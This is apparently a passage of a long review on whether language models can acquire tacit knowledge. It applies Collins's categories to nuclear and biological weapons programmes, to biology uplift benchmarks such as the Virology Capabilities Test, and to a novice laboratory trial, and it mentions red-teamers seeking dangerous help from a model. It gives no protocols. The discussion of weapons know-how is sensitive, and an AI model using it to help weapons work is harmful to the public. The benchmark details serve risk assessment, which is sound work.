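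The line between speech and writing is also less sharp than the argument suggests. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages as spoken discourse if the writers already know one another from meeting face to face. A research group's emails would therefore give a model, as text, some of the discourse that Collins and Thorne consider essential. At present, privacy is the main reason models don't learn from such emails.

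Collins and Thorne imagine placing a model among physicists to learn from their talk. They think it would need to move through groups in roughly the order that people do. If engineers could arrange this, researchers could vary a model's upbringing in experiments that would be unethical with children. But Collins and Thorne also warn that a model that absorbed speech from everywhere would lack the protection against cranks that scientists get by controlling who takes part in their discussions.

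These concessions change the claim, because if a model could learn collective tacit knowledge by listening to the right people in the right order, that knowledge is not beyond machines in principle.

### Earlier predictions about chess, driving and language

Claims about what computers will never do have often been wrong, and Collins discusses one of the best-known examples. Hubert Dreyfus predicted that no computer would beat a chess grandmaster. He thought that grandmasters took in the board as a whole, while a computer had to work through a tree of possible moves that soon grew too large. Collins says Dreyfus was right about how people and computers played at the time. But to everyone's surprise, computers only had to look a little further ahead to win nearly every game.

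Dreyfus also claimed that computers could never drive, because driving depends on bodily skill that nobody can write down as instructions. Collins thought instead that a machine could have the bodily skill but could not drive to a destination through traffic, because that takes social knowledge. Lowney observes that cars now do this. He concludes that the two men were "Not really" wrong, because he thinks they identified real and important human abilities. Their mistake, in his view, was to present these abilities as limits that science could not pass, so they have to give up a claim each time a machine passes one.

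Lowney's answer describes their philosophy fairly but is too lenient about the prediction. Collins said that machines would not drive in traffic, and they do. He could reply, as he did about the breadmaker, that a driverless car is a social prosthesis, and that other drivers, pedestrians and the company's staff make up for what it lacks. That might be true, and one could test it by sending a car trained in one city to another with quite different driving habits. But human drivers also rely on other people to make allowances, so this reply would not show that the car lacks something every human driver has.

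Collins's prediction about language was more central to his argument. In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), he argued that a machine using deep learning, the training of large neural networks, could not master human language unless it was embedded in human society. Baum (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, describes one test in which Collins used Google Translate to translate "I field at short leg", a cricket phrase, into other languages and back. It came back intact from Hindi and Afrikaans, whose speakers often play cricket. From French it came back as "I plant with short leg", and from Chinese as "I'm on short legs". When Baum tried Chinese again, he got a different wrong answer.

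Baum thought Collins was probably right about the limits of deep learning. Baum knew almost nothing about cricket, but he could see that the program had turned a verb into a noun, and he concluded that it had no conception of grammar. He was more doubtful that a machine would need to take part in society. In a survey he and two colleagues published in 2011, most experts on general AI thought a machine would probably not need a body, and that communicating by text or voice would be enough. Baum suspected they were right.

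The experts have turned out to be closer to the truth than Collins about ordinary language. Neural networks now write grammatical prose in many languages, and judges in several imitation games have been unable to tell models from people. Collins acknowledged in 2024 that learning from the internet works "brilliantly" for writing fluent English. Baum reports that Collins wanted a stricter test than the ones machines had passed by then, with highly skilled judges who could ask about anything over a long period. The Finnish games that GPT-5.2 played lasted up to 100 minutes, which partly meets this standard, but the judges were not specialists in exposing machines.

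Collins now has different doubts about language models. In 2024 he argued that they lack a moral compass, and in 2026 he and Thorne argued that models cannot follow science at the research frontier. Collins and Thorne also find it very hard to see how computers could contribute to policy questions such as when to impose a lockdown, where people's judgements vary with their moral codes and circumstances.

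He defends this habit by saying that outside critics should act as an opposing team and argue that engineers will never manage some feat without a particular ingredient. If the engineers then manage it, everyone learns something about the feat. This is a sensible way to conduct research, and his work has produced better questions than most. But it also makes his predictions partly challenges, so someone who needs to know what models will be able to do next year should give them less weight than forecasts.

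### Belonging to a group and predicting its judgements

Participants in this debate often conflate the claim that a model is not a member of the group with the claim that it cannot predict what members would judge. People often predict the judgments of groups they don't belong to. A pollster can forecast an election in a country where she can't vote, and Collins, who was never a physicist, marked answers about gravitational waves much as the physicists did.

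Collins's evidence is nearly all about membership in a group. Current models do not grow up in families, and physicists do not invite them to meetings or hold them responsible for what they say. They therefore lack collective tacit knowledge in his sense, since having it means sharing in the life of a group. This gives us some reason to expect their predictions to be poor, but it does not measure how accurate they are.

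Where people have written a great deal, the evidence is mostly against the claim that models cannot predict. Finnish judges accepted GPT-5.2's replies as Finnish, and it could hardly have written such replies without anticipating what would seem odd to them. The vaccine answers matched the judgement of medical scientists. When Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o records of expert tutors at work, it identified a habit of acknowledging effort that the tutors' own guide had not made a regular step.

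These examples show that a system can often produce responses that a group's members would accept without being a member. None of them tests prediction alone, though. A model can pass as a Finn by avoiding difficult subjects, and developers may have corrected the answer about vaccines.

Research may be a harder case, because there may be little writing about what counts as good work on a new question. The fringe-paper survey included only physicists, so it is not evidence about whether a model could have predicted their decisions.

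Poor research by a model would not settle the question either, because the model might still predict correctly that researchers in the field would reject it, in the same way that many people who write a bad novel can tell that it is bad. To test this, one would have to ask the model for its prediction before the researchers judged the work.

Models may also fail to use a judgement that they could make if asked. In Collins and Thorne's apocalypse puzzle, for example, no model mentioned the value of a goat unprompted. A member of a group usually notices what matters without being asked. This difference is important for people new to a practice, because they do not know which questions to ask.

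Some things depend on belonging to a group, however good the predictions are. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) discusses the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about problems solved with AI. A new proof normally leads to talks, seminars and collaborations, and draws newcomers into the field. Tao observed that this often does not happen when the person who prompted the model cannot answer questions about the result. In July 2026, for instance, someone announced that they had used an AI model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. Mathematicians could check it with a brief calculation, but Tao still wrote his own explanation of it as an exercise.

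Chuma and colleagues conclude that such results are correct but are not rooted in anyone's tacit knowledge. Tao's remarks are one mathematician's impression of a recent trend, and better explanations, perhaps from the models themselves, might help. Still, correct predictions of which theorems mathematicians would value would not give the field a new colleague who could take part in its discussions.

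How well a model can predict a group's judgements probably depends mainly on how much those judgements appear in writing it can read. People reveal a great deal about their judgements of manners and mainstream medicine in writing, while a few physicists deciding what to ignore leave much less on the page. Groups that keep their discussions secret, as weapons teams usually do, leave the least, although some members may later give interviews or write memoirs.

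## Which kinds of tacit knowledge weapons work has needed

Sociologists have learned about skill in weapons programmes largely by interviewing people who worked in them. They usually treat tacit knowledge as one thing, so a single study may mix evidence about unwritten facts, manual skill and a group's shared judgement. A language model could learn some of these from text much more easily than others, so the evidence needs sorting by kind before it can be used to judge what a model might learn.

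### Whether nuclear weapons could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that it may be possible to uninvent nuclear weapons, contrary to the conventional view that the knowledge of how to make them is permanent. People can store and copy explicit knowledge, so it survives almost anything once enough of them have it, but tacit knowledge survives only while people practise it and teach it to others. If designing a nuclear weapon depends on tacit knowledge, and all design work stops for long enough (they suggest two generations), the ability could disappear. People could later rebuild the weapons, but they would have to reinvent much of the design instead of copying it from old documents.

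MacKenzie and Spinardi used "tacit knowledge" broadly enough to cover all three kinds that Collins separated fifteen years later. An argument about loss doesn't require that distinction, because a trick nobody bothered to write down and the skill of a trained hand are both lost when the last person who has them dies. But the trick could have been written down, so evidence that a weapons programme could lose its knowledge doesn't show that text could never have contained it.

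Part of the evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), the physicist Eugene Wigner told a colleague that designing the bomb would be easy once the laboratory had the nuclear material. The first plan provided for 43 people, including the secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

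The physicists had clearly underestimated the engineering, but this is weak evidence about tacit knowledge, because once an engineering problem is solved, the solution may go into a report that others can follow. Their later work on the physics of fluids is more relevant. Most of the team did not know the field well, and they reportedly got most of their intuitive understanding of it from discussions with a British specialist, Geoffrey Taylor. Since Taylor conveyed it by talking, at least some of this knowledge was relational.

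MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories about unclassified matters. The designers said their computer models left out some of the physics, and they needed judgement to know how far to trust the results. One had tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook but couldn't, because it was "too dynamic". A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Estimates of how many good designers the United States had in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to seventy.

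Some of the knowledge the interviewees described is easy to classify. Production staff learned to fill gaps in the specifications, since specifying everything would have been endless. This knowledge is relational, because people could have stated any one item even if they could never have listed them all. The machinists' skill was somatic. The skill of inspectors who judged some surfaces by eye was probably somatic too, since no instrument the laboratory had tried did it as well.

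The designers' judgement is harder to classify. Younger designers learned it by working in a small group with older ones, who reviewed their proposals and rejected most of them, so it seems like collective knowledge. But a designer's sense of when to distrust a model may also rest on memories of particular tests, which he could describe if asked about a particular case. The failed textbook doesn't show which kind of knowledge this is, because a textbook on a fast-changing subject might fail just by going out of date.

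MacKenzie and Spinardi warn that some of this testimony came from people who were resisting a ban on nuclear testing and had an interest in saying that their judgement was irreplaceable. So they also looked at how the ability had spread. The second American laboratory, Livermore, had access to Los Alamos's documents but poor relations with its staff. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed, and it had no success until 1955. These failures are weaker evidence of the need for tacit knowledge than they seem, because Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos.

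Other countries' programmes had little personal contact with earlier ones, yet their first tests all succeeded, as far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish. They accept this as evidence against a strong version of their view, but reply that even the Soviet and British programmes, which both began by trying to copy an American design, ended up reinventing much of it. That may be true, but a country that reinvents a weapon still has the weapon.

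They argue that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense", and they give three qualifications. People in later programmes know from earlier ones roughly how hard the task is. These people can also draw on tacit knowledge from civilian nuclear power and other military technology. Finally, nobody can rule out simpler routes to a crude weapon.

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in the 1990s, which gave the laboratories a reason to preserve what their designers knew. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied the laboratories, describes designers training successors to look after weapons they cannot test and trying to make sense of test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had long sat in filing cabinets. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons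 complex, alongside changes to its materials, institutions and what people think the weapons are for.

### How scholars of biological weapons took up the idea

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid for programmes to keep former weapons scientists from selling their skills. In *Bioweapons proliferation* (2006), Kathleen Vogel examined scientists from one biological weapons facility in Kazakhstan. She found that existing ideas of tacit knowledge were not good enough for deciding such policies, and called for ways to measure how much the scientists' knowledge erodes over time.

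One measure might not be enough, because a programme could lose one of Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge long before another. A scientist who has not worked for ten years may have lost manual skills but still remember the tips colleagues gave her, or have them in a notebook. Her sense of what a good team would accept may depend on whether she still sees the team. These examples are guesses about how fast each kind decays.

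Knowledge can also become less tacit while people are still using it. In *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, Revill and Jefferson (2014) argue that information and communications technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. They also argue that people who ignore tacit knowledge will misjudge the threat, because they will not understand why past programmes had such difficulty. The abstract calls the concept "somewhat slippery" and does not mention Collins's three kinds, so readers have to infer which kinds are involved.

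Relational knowledge is the most likely to erode in this way. Someone who is stuck can ask a question on a forum, and the answer stays there for others to read. Video can show what a written description leaves out, although the viewer still has to practise. Video calls might let an outsider join some of the conversations through which a group passes on its judgement, if the group agreed. Of these sources, a model trained on text would gain most from forums.

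In *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014) looked at how people use the idea of tacit knowledge in arguments about synthetic biology, a field that aims to make biology easier to engineer. They drew on years of attending meetings of biologists and security specialists, and on a workshop they organised for both groups. They argue that institutions on both sides tend to ignore tacit knowledge when it gets in the way of their aims, and bring it up when it helps.

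At the workshop, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past biological weapons programmes, described how poor organisation and reliance on unwritten skill had held those programmes back. A synthetic biologist replied that many such problems would disappear because the field had become a form of engineering. This alarmed security specialists. Other synthetic biologists then said that "de-skilling" had never meant that anyone could do the work. One of them pointed out that an aircraft consists of well-understood parts, but few ordinary people could build and fly one.

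Marris and colleagues think the biologists changed their position to suit the moment, though apparently not consciously. Collins's distinctions allow a more charitable reading. Standard parts and reliable instructions may replace unwritten tips and some manual skill, while a complicated project still needs a large team and good organisation. The first biologist and the one who mentioned aircraft could both be right if they were talking about different kinds of knowledge. They were also different people, so their disagreement does not show that either changed position.

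There is stronger evidence that policy documents neglect tacit knowledge. Marris and colleagues list several influential reports on biosecurity and synthetic biology, none of which uses the term. Where officials did use it, its meaning shifted. One background paper for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, said that web technologies help people transfer tacit knowledge. A later paper described the need for tacit knowledge as a new and growing trend. Marris and colleagues object that the first paper overlooks stronger forms of tacit knowledge, such as techniques people learn by trial and error or from a master. In Collins's terms, these are mostly somatic.

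They also think that security organisations have a reason to play down tacit knowledge, because acknowledging its importance would make the threat look smaller. One American official joked that he and his colleagues were "paid to be paranoid". Sociologists have an interest too, since their advice is worth more if tacit knowledge is a serious obstacle. These interests don't prove anyone wrong, so it is more useful to look at what happened in a particular programme.

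### Anthrax production at Stepnogorsk

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley uses the production of a Soviet anthrax weapon at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, to argue that written instructions are not enough. An institute in Russia had designed the weapon and sent the Stepnogorsk plant extensive protocols and samples, but the plant's staff could not produce it from these. A team from the institute had to come and work beside them to fill the gaps in their knowledge. Adapting the protocol to the plant then took three more years of experiments and tests. The plant took five years in all to produce the weapon, and the result still differed from the original. She says that the Soviet smallpox weapon also required its designers to help on site.

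Ouagrham-Gormley does not classify these difficulties by Collins's three kinds. Her account is too brief to classify them all with confidence, but some classifications are more plausible than others.

| Obstacle or outcome | Most plausible kind | Why the sorting is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The protocols had gaps that the visiting team filled | Relational, probably with some somatic | The visitors may have explained things, demonstrated them or both |
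| The plant's staff had different expertise from the designers | Somatic or collective, depending on what they lacked | The account does not identify the missing skills |
| The plant had different equipment and infrastructure | Local adaptation | The designers may have relied on some feature of their own equipment without noticing, which would make it relational |
| Environmental conditions were different | Local adaptation | Staff can measure and record some conditions, but others may matter without anyone knowing |
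| The final product differed from the original | Local adaptation | Someone had to decide that the difference was acceptable, perhaps by a written standard or perhaps by shared judgement |

The three years of adaptation fit none of the kinds well. The designers had never worked at Stepnogorsk, so they could not have withheld or forgotten to mention how to do the work there. Nobody had this knowledge until the staff and their visitors produced it by experiment. A model trained on everything the institute had written would have lacked it too, though general science might still have suggested what to try first. The boundary between adaptation and tacit skill is not sharp, because experienced people are often better at such troubleshooting for reasons they cannot fully state.

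That leaves about two years attributable to gaps in the documents. As with the laser that Collins studied, people who had already succeeded had to pass something on in person. But we can't tell from the visit whether they passed on overlooked details, which a longer document could have contained, or techniques that the staff had to practise. The account contains no clear evidence of collective knowledge in Collins's sense.

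Secrecy also makes the case harder to interpret. Ouagrham-Gormley notes that covert programmes tend to organise their work in ways that hinder learning, to avoid detection. If secrecy kept the designers and the plant's staff apart, some of the delay came from the rules about who could talk to whom. Colleagues who were free to talk might have written the same knowledge down or explained it by telephone. The staff were also trying to make a weapon for a state at an industrial plant, so the five years are a poor guide to how long a smaller task would take.

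### Reservoirs of knowledge and Collins's three kinds

Ouagrham-Gormley divides tacit knowledge in her own way, into several reservoirs that each hold knowledge the others lack. Individuals have personal knowledge, which they build up over years of practice and may not know they have. A team has communal knowledge, which is more than the sum of what its members know and tends to disappear when they separate. Organisations have knowledge in their culture, meaning their habits of working and reasoning, and in how they arrange work.

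Ouagrham-Gormley classifies knowledge by who has it and Collins by why it is tacit, so these reservoirs do not correspond to relational, somatic and collective knowledge. Personal knowledge, for example, includes both manual skill, which is somatic, and unnoticed habits, which are relational.

Communal knowledge is the easiest to mistake for Collins's collective knowledge. In a restaurant kitchen, one cook may know how long the old oven takes to heat up, while another knows which supplier delivers late. The kitchen suffers if either cook leaves, yet each could write down what they know. Knowing how close to stand to a stranger is collective knowledge. Nearly every adult in a society has it, so the society loses nothing when one of them leaves.

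Each member of the kitchen has part of its knowledge, while the members of the society share theirs. When knowledge is divided, a language model trained on text from every member of a team might put together a whole that no member has. In a simulation described earlier, a program pieced together a description this way by questioning employees, but the facts were already in words. This approach would be less help with a shared judgement that no member could state.

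Real teams usually have both knowledge that is divided among their members and a shared way of judging. People who work together for years come to agree, without discussing it, on when a result is good enough or whose doubts to take seriously. Under Collins's later account of society as groups within groups, this agreement would be collective knowledge on a small scale. The American bomb designers seem to have had both kinds, since individuals contributed their own experience to a review in which the group judged every proposal. When Ouagrham-Gormley says that a team's knowledge exceeds the sum of its members', she could mean either kind.

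Organisational culture comes closer to collective knowledge, since new employees learn it mainly by working there. An organisation chart, by contrast, is explicit, and putting two laboratories in the same building is not knowledge, although it may help people learn from one another. Such arrangements can decide whether a programme succeeds, but people would still have to make them even if a language model could describe them completely.

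### Whether the elements of success can be put into words

Brent and McKelvey (2025) make the opposing case in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND. They think safety assessments have relied too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier and may create a false sense of security. They identify elements of success in technical projects that language models can describe in words, drawing on the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who made an explosive through complex chemical work and on past efforts to document biological procedures. They also held conversations with three models from 2024 and concluded that such models could already guide a motivated user.

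Ouagrham-Gormley answers this kind of argument, though she does not name Brent and McKelvey. She says that a model's instructions are explicit information like any other, and that even correct instructions do not give anyone laboratory skill or the ability to adjust to local conditions. If the instructions contain errors, a beginner will not be able to tell. She also accuses some analysts of defining tacit knowledge narrowly, as tips that someone could easily write down.

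Collins would call those tips relational knowledge, and Brent and McKelvey's argument is strongest for this kind. If a project fails because nobody told the learner some fact, a model that supplies the fact removes the obstacle. Ouagrham-Gormley is concerned with manual skill, which is somatic, and with the knowledge of teams and organisations. She accepts that people can make one form of tacit knowledge explicit by working together and talking directly, but she objects to treating that form as all of tacit knowledge.

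Both sides may therefore be right about the kind of tacit knowledge they are discussing, but they still disagree about how much the part that can be put into words helps with the rest. Advice can help without conferring skill, because it can shorten practice, as it does for someone learning to ride a bicycle. But a beginner may be unable to carry out every element that a model can describe. Ouagrham-Gormley's point about errors also depends on the task, since some mistakes are obvious as soon as the learner sees the result, while others look like success until much later.

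The Norwegian case shows that one determined person managed difficult technical work, but it is little evidence of how often people fail, since it is an example of someone who succeeded. It also concerns chemistry. Marris and colleagues cite a study of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make both chemical and biological weapons, which suggested that biological weapons seem to require more tacit knowledge. They point out that Polanyi and Collins found tacit knowledge in every field, but even a difference of degree would weaken the comparison between the Norwegian case and biological weapons work.

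Ouagrham-Gormley's cases have the opposite weakness, because they come mainly from large programmes that predate language models, whose staff could read documents but could not ask a model questions. She replies that someone competent must still judge a model's answers and test them in a laboratory. That is plausible for a complete beginner, but many people fall between beginner and expert, and the historical cases do not show how much a model would help them.

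Brent and McKelvey are also assessing a different task from hers. Their example covers one technical step, whereas she insists that a biological agent is not yet a weapon and that a programme can fail at any of several later stages, each of which needs different skills. A reader could accept all their claims about the step and still agree with her about the programme. It might still be reasonable to worry about the step alone, if success there could cause harm without the later stages.

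Brent and McKelvey call for better benchmarks (sets of test questions or tasks for models) built around the elements of success they identify. Ouagrham-Gormley instead wants researchers to observe scientists using AI tools in real experiments and record where the tools help and where the scientists get stuck.

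## What tests of tacit knowledge in biology models measure

AI developers test biology models for tacit knowledge because they suspect that novices fail for lack of it. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its flagship model, OpenAI says it wants to know whether a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It supposes that one of the main obstacles is learning to work in a laboratory, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (working out why an experiment failed). So it gives models questions about both and compares their scores with those of scientists.

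Some developers use the term "tacit knowledge" loosely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, puts one test under the heading of formal and tacit knowledge, although the test's questions typically require information from a particular scientific paper. The answers are already in print, so Collins would call this knowledge explicit. As expected, scores rose sharply when models could search a collection of the papers. We have to look at what a test's questions require to find out which of Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge it could detect.

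### The Virology Capabilities Test

OpenAI and Anthropic use the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025. It consists of 322 questions from SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks. Virologists who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question describes a laboratory problem in detail, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. An answer earns credit only if it selects all the true statements and no false ones.

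Thirty-six virologists scored 22.1 per cent on average. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could look up anything, but could not consult colleagues or language models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the leading model of the time did better than 94 per cent of the virologists, even on questions in their own sub-areas.

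The latest models score higher still. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a score of 59 per cent, up from 47 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI reports 55.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, from September. SecureBio ran the test on Astra separately and got 57.8 per cent, the highest score it had seen. The scores for Opus 5 and Astra are too close to rank the two models, and they were calculated differently. Anthropic gives the best result from several versions of Opus 5, while OpenAI counts refused questions as wrong in its main figure and SecureBio excludes refused questions.

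The scoring rule also makes the virologists look less knowledgeable than they are. Suppose someone judges each statement correctly with probability q, and a question has n statements. If the judgements are independent, the chance of full credit is

qⁿ.

Someone who judges 80 per cent of statements correctly gets full credit on about 21 per cent of seven-statement questions, and someone who judges 92 per cent correctly gets full credit on about 56 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide because they assume that judgements are independent, which real ones are not. Still, they suggest that the large gap between the virologists and the newest models could come from a much smaller difference in how often they judge a single statement correctly.

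### Whether a written answer can test more than relational knowledge

Every question in the VCT has a written answer, so the test seems not to measure tacit knowledge at all. Brent and McKelvey, who criticise developers' safety assessments for relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier, would have to accept this. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their paper, they define knowledge as no longer tacit once someone can put it into words. Collins would count a laboratory's unwritten habit as relational tacit knowledge until a virologist wrote a question about it.

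A written test can sometimes detect more than relational knowledge if it asks many new questions, though a single question usually can't. Suppose an examiner describes a hundred awkward situations and asks which of two remarks would be tactless in each. Test takers answer with a single letter and never have to state a rule of tact. Someone who gets nearly all of them right can predict a group's collective judgement, whether or not they belong to the group.

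Images can also be used to test knowledge that words do not contain. A scientist may see at once from a photograph that cells are unhealthy, but writing down "unhealthy" does not capture the trained eye behind that judgement. A model that accepts images can take this kind of test. For movement, however, written questions can cover only causes and effects. A model may recognise from the results that someone measured a liquid badly, but this doesn't show whether it could help that person develop a steadier hand.

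If a written test detects collective knowledge, experienced people should largely agree on the answers even when they can't fully explain them. The VCT fits this description poorly, because if nearly every virologist shared the knowledge it tests, they should have scored much better than 22 per cent in their own sub-areas, even allowing for the strict scoring. The questions more likely depend on facts that some virologists have come across and others have not. That would make the knowledge mostly relational and help explain the models' success, since a model can learn from the scattered experience of many laboratories.

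*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a newer test, comes closer to measuring collective judgement. Sivakumar and colleagues at the software company Benchling built it from changes that scientists had made to published laboratory procedures, according to *K-Bench* (2026), a survey and test of scientific AI agents. Models did comparatively well at reasoning from experimental evidence to a conclusion, but worse at identifying which approach an expert would think most likely or best.

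Collins would expect this pattern, but it comes from an informal analysis of the models' failures. A scientist may also have changed a procedure because of equipment in her laboratory that the model had no information about. To separate these explanations, Benchling could show the same choices to scientists from other laboratories. If they agreed with the original scientist, the model would be missing a judgement that the field shares; otherwise, it would probably be missing a local fact.

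### Troubleshooting tests in recent system cards

OpenAI gave Astra four tests of laboratory knowledge. OpenAI's models refuse some dangerous questions, so it reports two scores for each test, one counting refusals as wrong and the other counting them as right. The expert level in the table is roughly the score that one scientist in five would beat, except on the test made with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. For that test, it is the score OpenAI got by marking the experts' most common answer to each question.

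| Test | Expert level | Astra, refusals wrong | Astra, refusals right | What it can mainly detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | Relational knowledge, and some perceptual judgement where there is an image |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | Explicit knowledge of published procedures |
| Gryphon Scientific questions (60) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | Relational knowledge |
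| TroubleshootingBench (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | Relational knowledge |

OpenAI's description of the Gryphon questions fits relational knowledge well. To answer the tacit knowledge questions, an outsider would have to track down paper authors or know people in the field. The troubleshooting questions are supposed to be obscure to anyone who hasn't tried the procedure. But even if people can discover an answer only by trying the procedure, they can then write it down for others.

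Refusals greatly affect scores on this test. The two scores imply that Astra answered about 38 questions correctly and 6 incorrectly, and refused 16. It was right on about 86 per cent of the questions it answered, which is above the expert level, though the refused questions may have been harder or easier than the rest. OpenAI cautions that some large jumps in the adjusted scores come mostly from training the model to refuse. It also thinks that this test and TroubleshootingBench may be close to no longer distinguishing between strong models, and is considering retiring both.

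For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists to write out procedures they had used, and to change several steps if they had adapted one from a publication. The scientists then described realistic mistakes and the failures that followed. ProtocolQA uses obvious errors in well-known published procedures. Astra did better on TroubleshootingBench than on ProtocolQA, both in raw score and compared with experts. One would expect the opposite if models mainly lacked unwritten knowledge.

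This could mean that models have learned more unwritten laboratory practice than people assume. It could equally mean that unpublished procedures often fail for reasons that can be worked out from published science, just as physicists could have worked out why the laser's lead had to be short. OpenAI also used different experts for the two tests, 19 for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench, so the expert baselines are not directly comparable. To find out how much unwritten knowledge a question requires, OpenAI could give it to scientists who know the theory well but have never done that kind of experiment.

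Anthropic treats a VCT score as notable if it reaches the virologists' average of 22.1 per cent, which recent models far exceed. It ran only automated tests on Opus 5 because it judged an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, to be more capable overall. It warns that such tests are limited in scope and designed to bring out a model's best performance, so they may not reflect how people use models in real research.

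Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, gives a reason to take this warning seriously. People who tried to get dangerous help from the model found that some of its figures were guesses and that its first plans were too optimistic. The model readily revised the plans when someone objected, but Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge it caught more of the errors, while others carried them forward.

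A troubleshooting question doesn't test for this problem because an expert has already chosen which details to include. In a laboratory, the learner must notice that something is wrong and decide what to tell the model. If she doesn't realise that a detail matters, she won't mention it. The same mismatch of salience kept physicists from asking about the lead. A high score on questions that include all the relevant details is therefore poor evidence that a model can help a learner who leaves some of them out.

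### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what novices could do at the bench. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience each had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks, including measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells and assembling DNA. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that modelled how researchers produce a virus.

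Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without language models and 77 to use it with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Neither group received instructions for the tasks. Participants had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, but they could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

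Four people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five with the internet only (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. If two more people with models had finished, that group would have had the higher rate.

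This result can't show that models make no difference. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. But the trial is good evidence against a very large effect under these conditions. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of people with models would complete the sequence, which would have been about 21 people instead of four. They also predicted about nine successes in the internet group, so they underestimated how hard the work was without a model too.

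After the main analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that access to a model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and a lower chance of success, though they put the probability of a benefit at about 86 per cent. People with models also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and a larger share of people with models than without completed 21 of them. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the estimate needs confirming because researchers who choose an analysis after the fact have more freedom to find a pattern.

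The trial does not show whether the low completion rates were due to a lack of somatic tacit knowledge, which Hong and colleagues say existing benchmarks fail to capture. Both groups had the same opportunity to practise and differed only in their access to models. A novice could fail because of poor manual skill, but also because she chose the wrong materials, misunderstood the goal or ran out of time. When participants asked for help with assembling DNA, the models often gave them incorrect sequences and reagents, which better manual skill would not have corrected.

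The results for growing cells are more informative. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be difficult because it requires clean technique and an eye for whether cells are healthy, both of which biologists traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet 55.3 per cent of the internet group and 68.8 per cent of the group with models succeeded without a teacher. The group with models also needed fewer attempts and finished about six days earlier on average.

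Models seem to have helped most with growing cells, a task that depends heavily on trained hands and eyes. The internet group did slightly better at DNA assembly, where much of the difficulty lay in choosing the right pieces. If written advice were useless for bodily skills, one would expect the reverse. The pattern also agrees with the coaching studies described earlier, in which a few well-chosen words made practice more effective. The evidence is only suggestive, because the difference in success at growing cells narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (P = 0.059) and participants could choose which tasks to spend their time on.

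Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey clean technique and the look of healthy cells better than text does. Collins called this ostensive knowledge, which is easy to show but hard to describe. The models could interpret images, but 40 per cent of the participants with access to them never uploaded an image, so the trial may understate what a model could teach someone who used it well.

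The trial provides even less evidence about collective tacit knowledge. Participants could read online forums but not post questions, and Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging. Nobody in either group learned from experienced biologists in person, so the trial didn't measure how much that would have helped. Hong and colleagues had also set numerical standards for success, such as the proportion of cells that had to be alive, so participants never had to know what other biologists would regard as good enough.

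### Novices at computers, and studies with newer models

Novices gain much more from models when they work only on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 people eight sets of biology problems, including the VCT, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. People who used models, again mostly from mid-2025, were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available.

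The difference between the ratios 4.16 and 1.4 does not measure somatic knowledge, because the two studies used different tasks, participants and standards of success. Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often did better than novices who used them. A novice in their study could raise her score by copying the model's answer, without learning anything. In Hong and colleagues' study, a novice who copied a plan still had to make it work in the laboratory.

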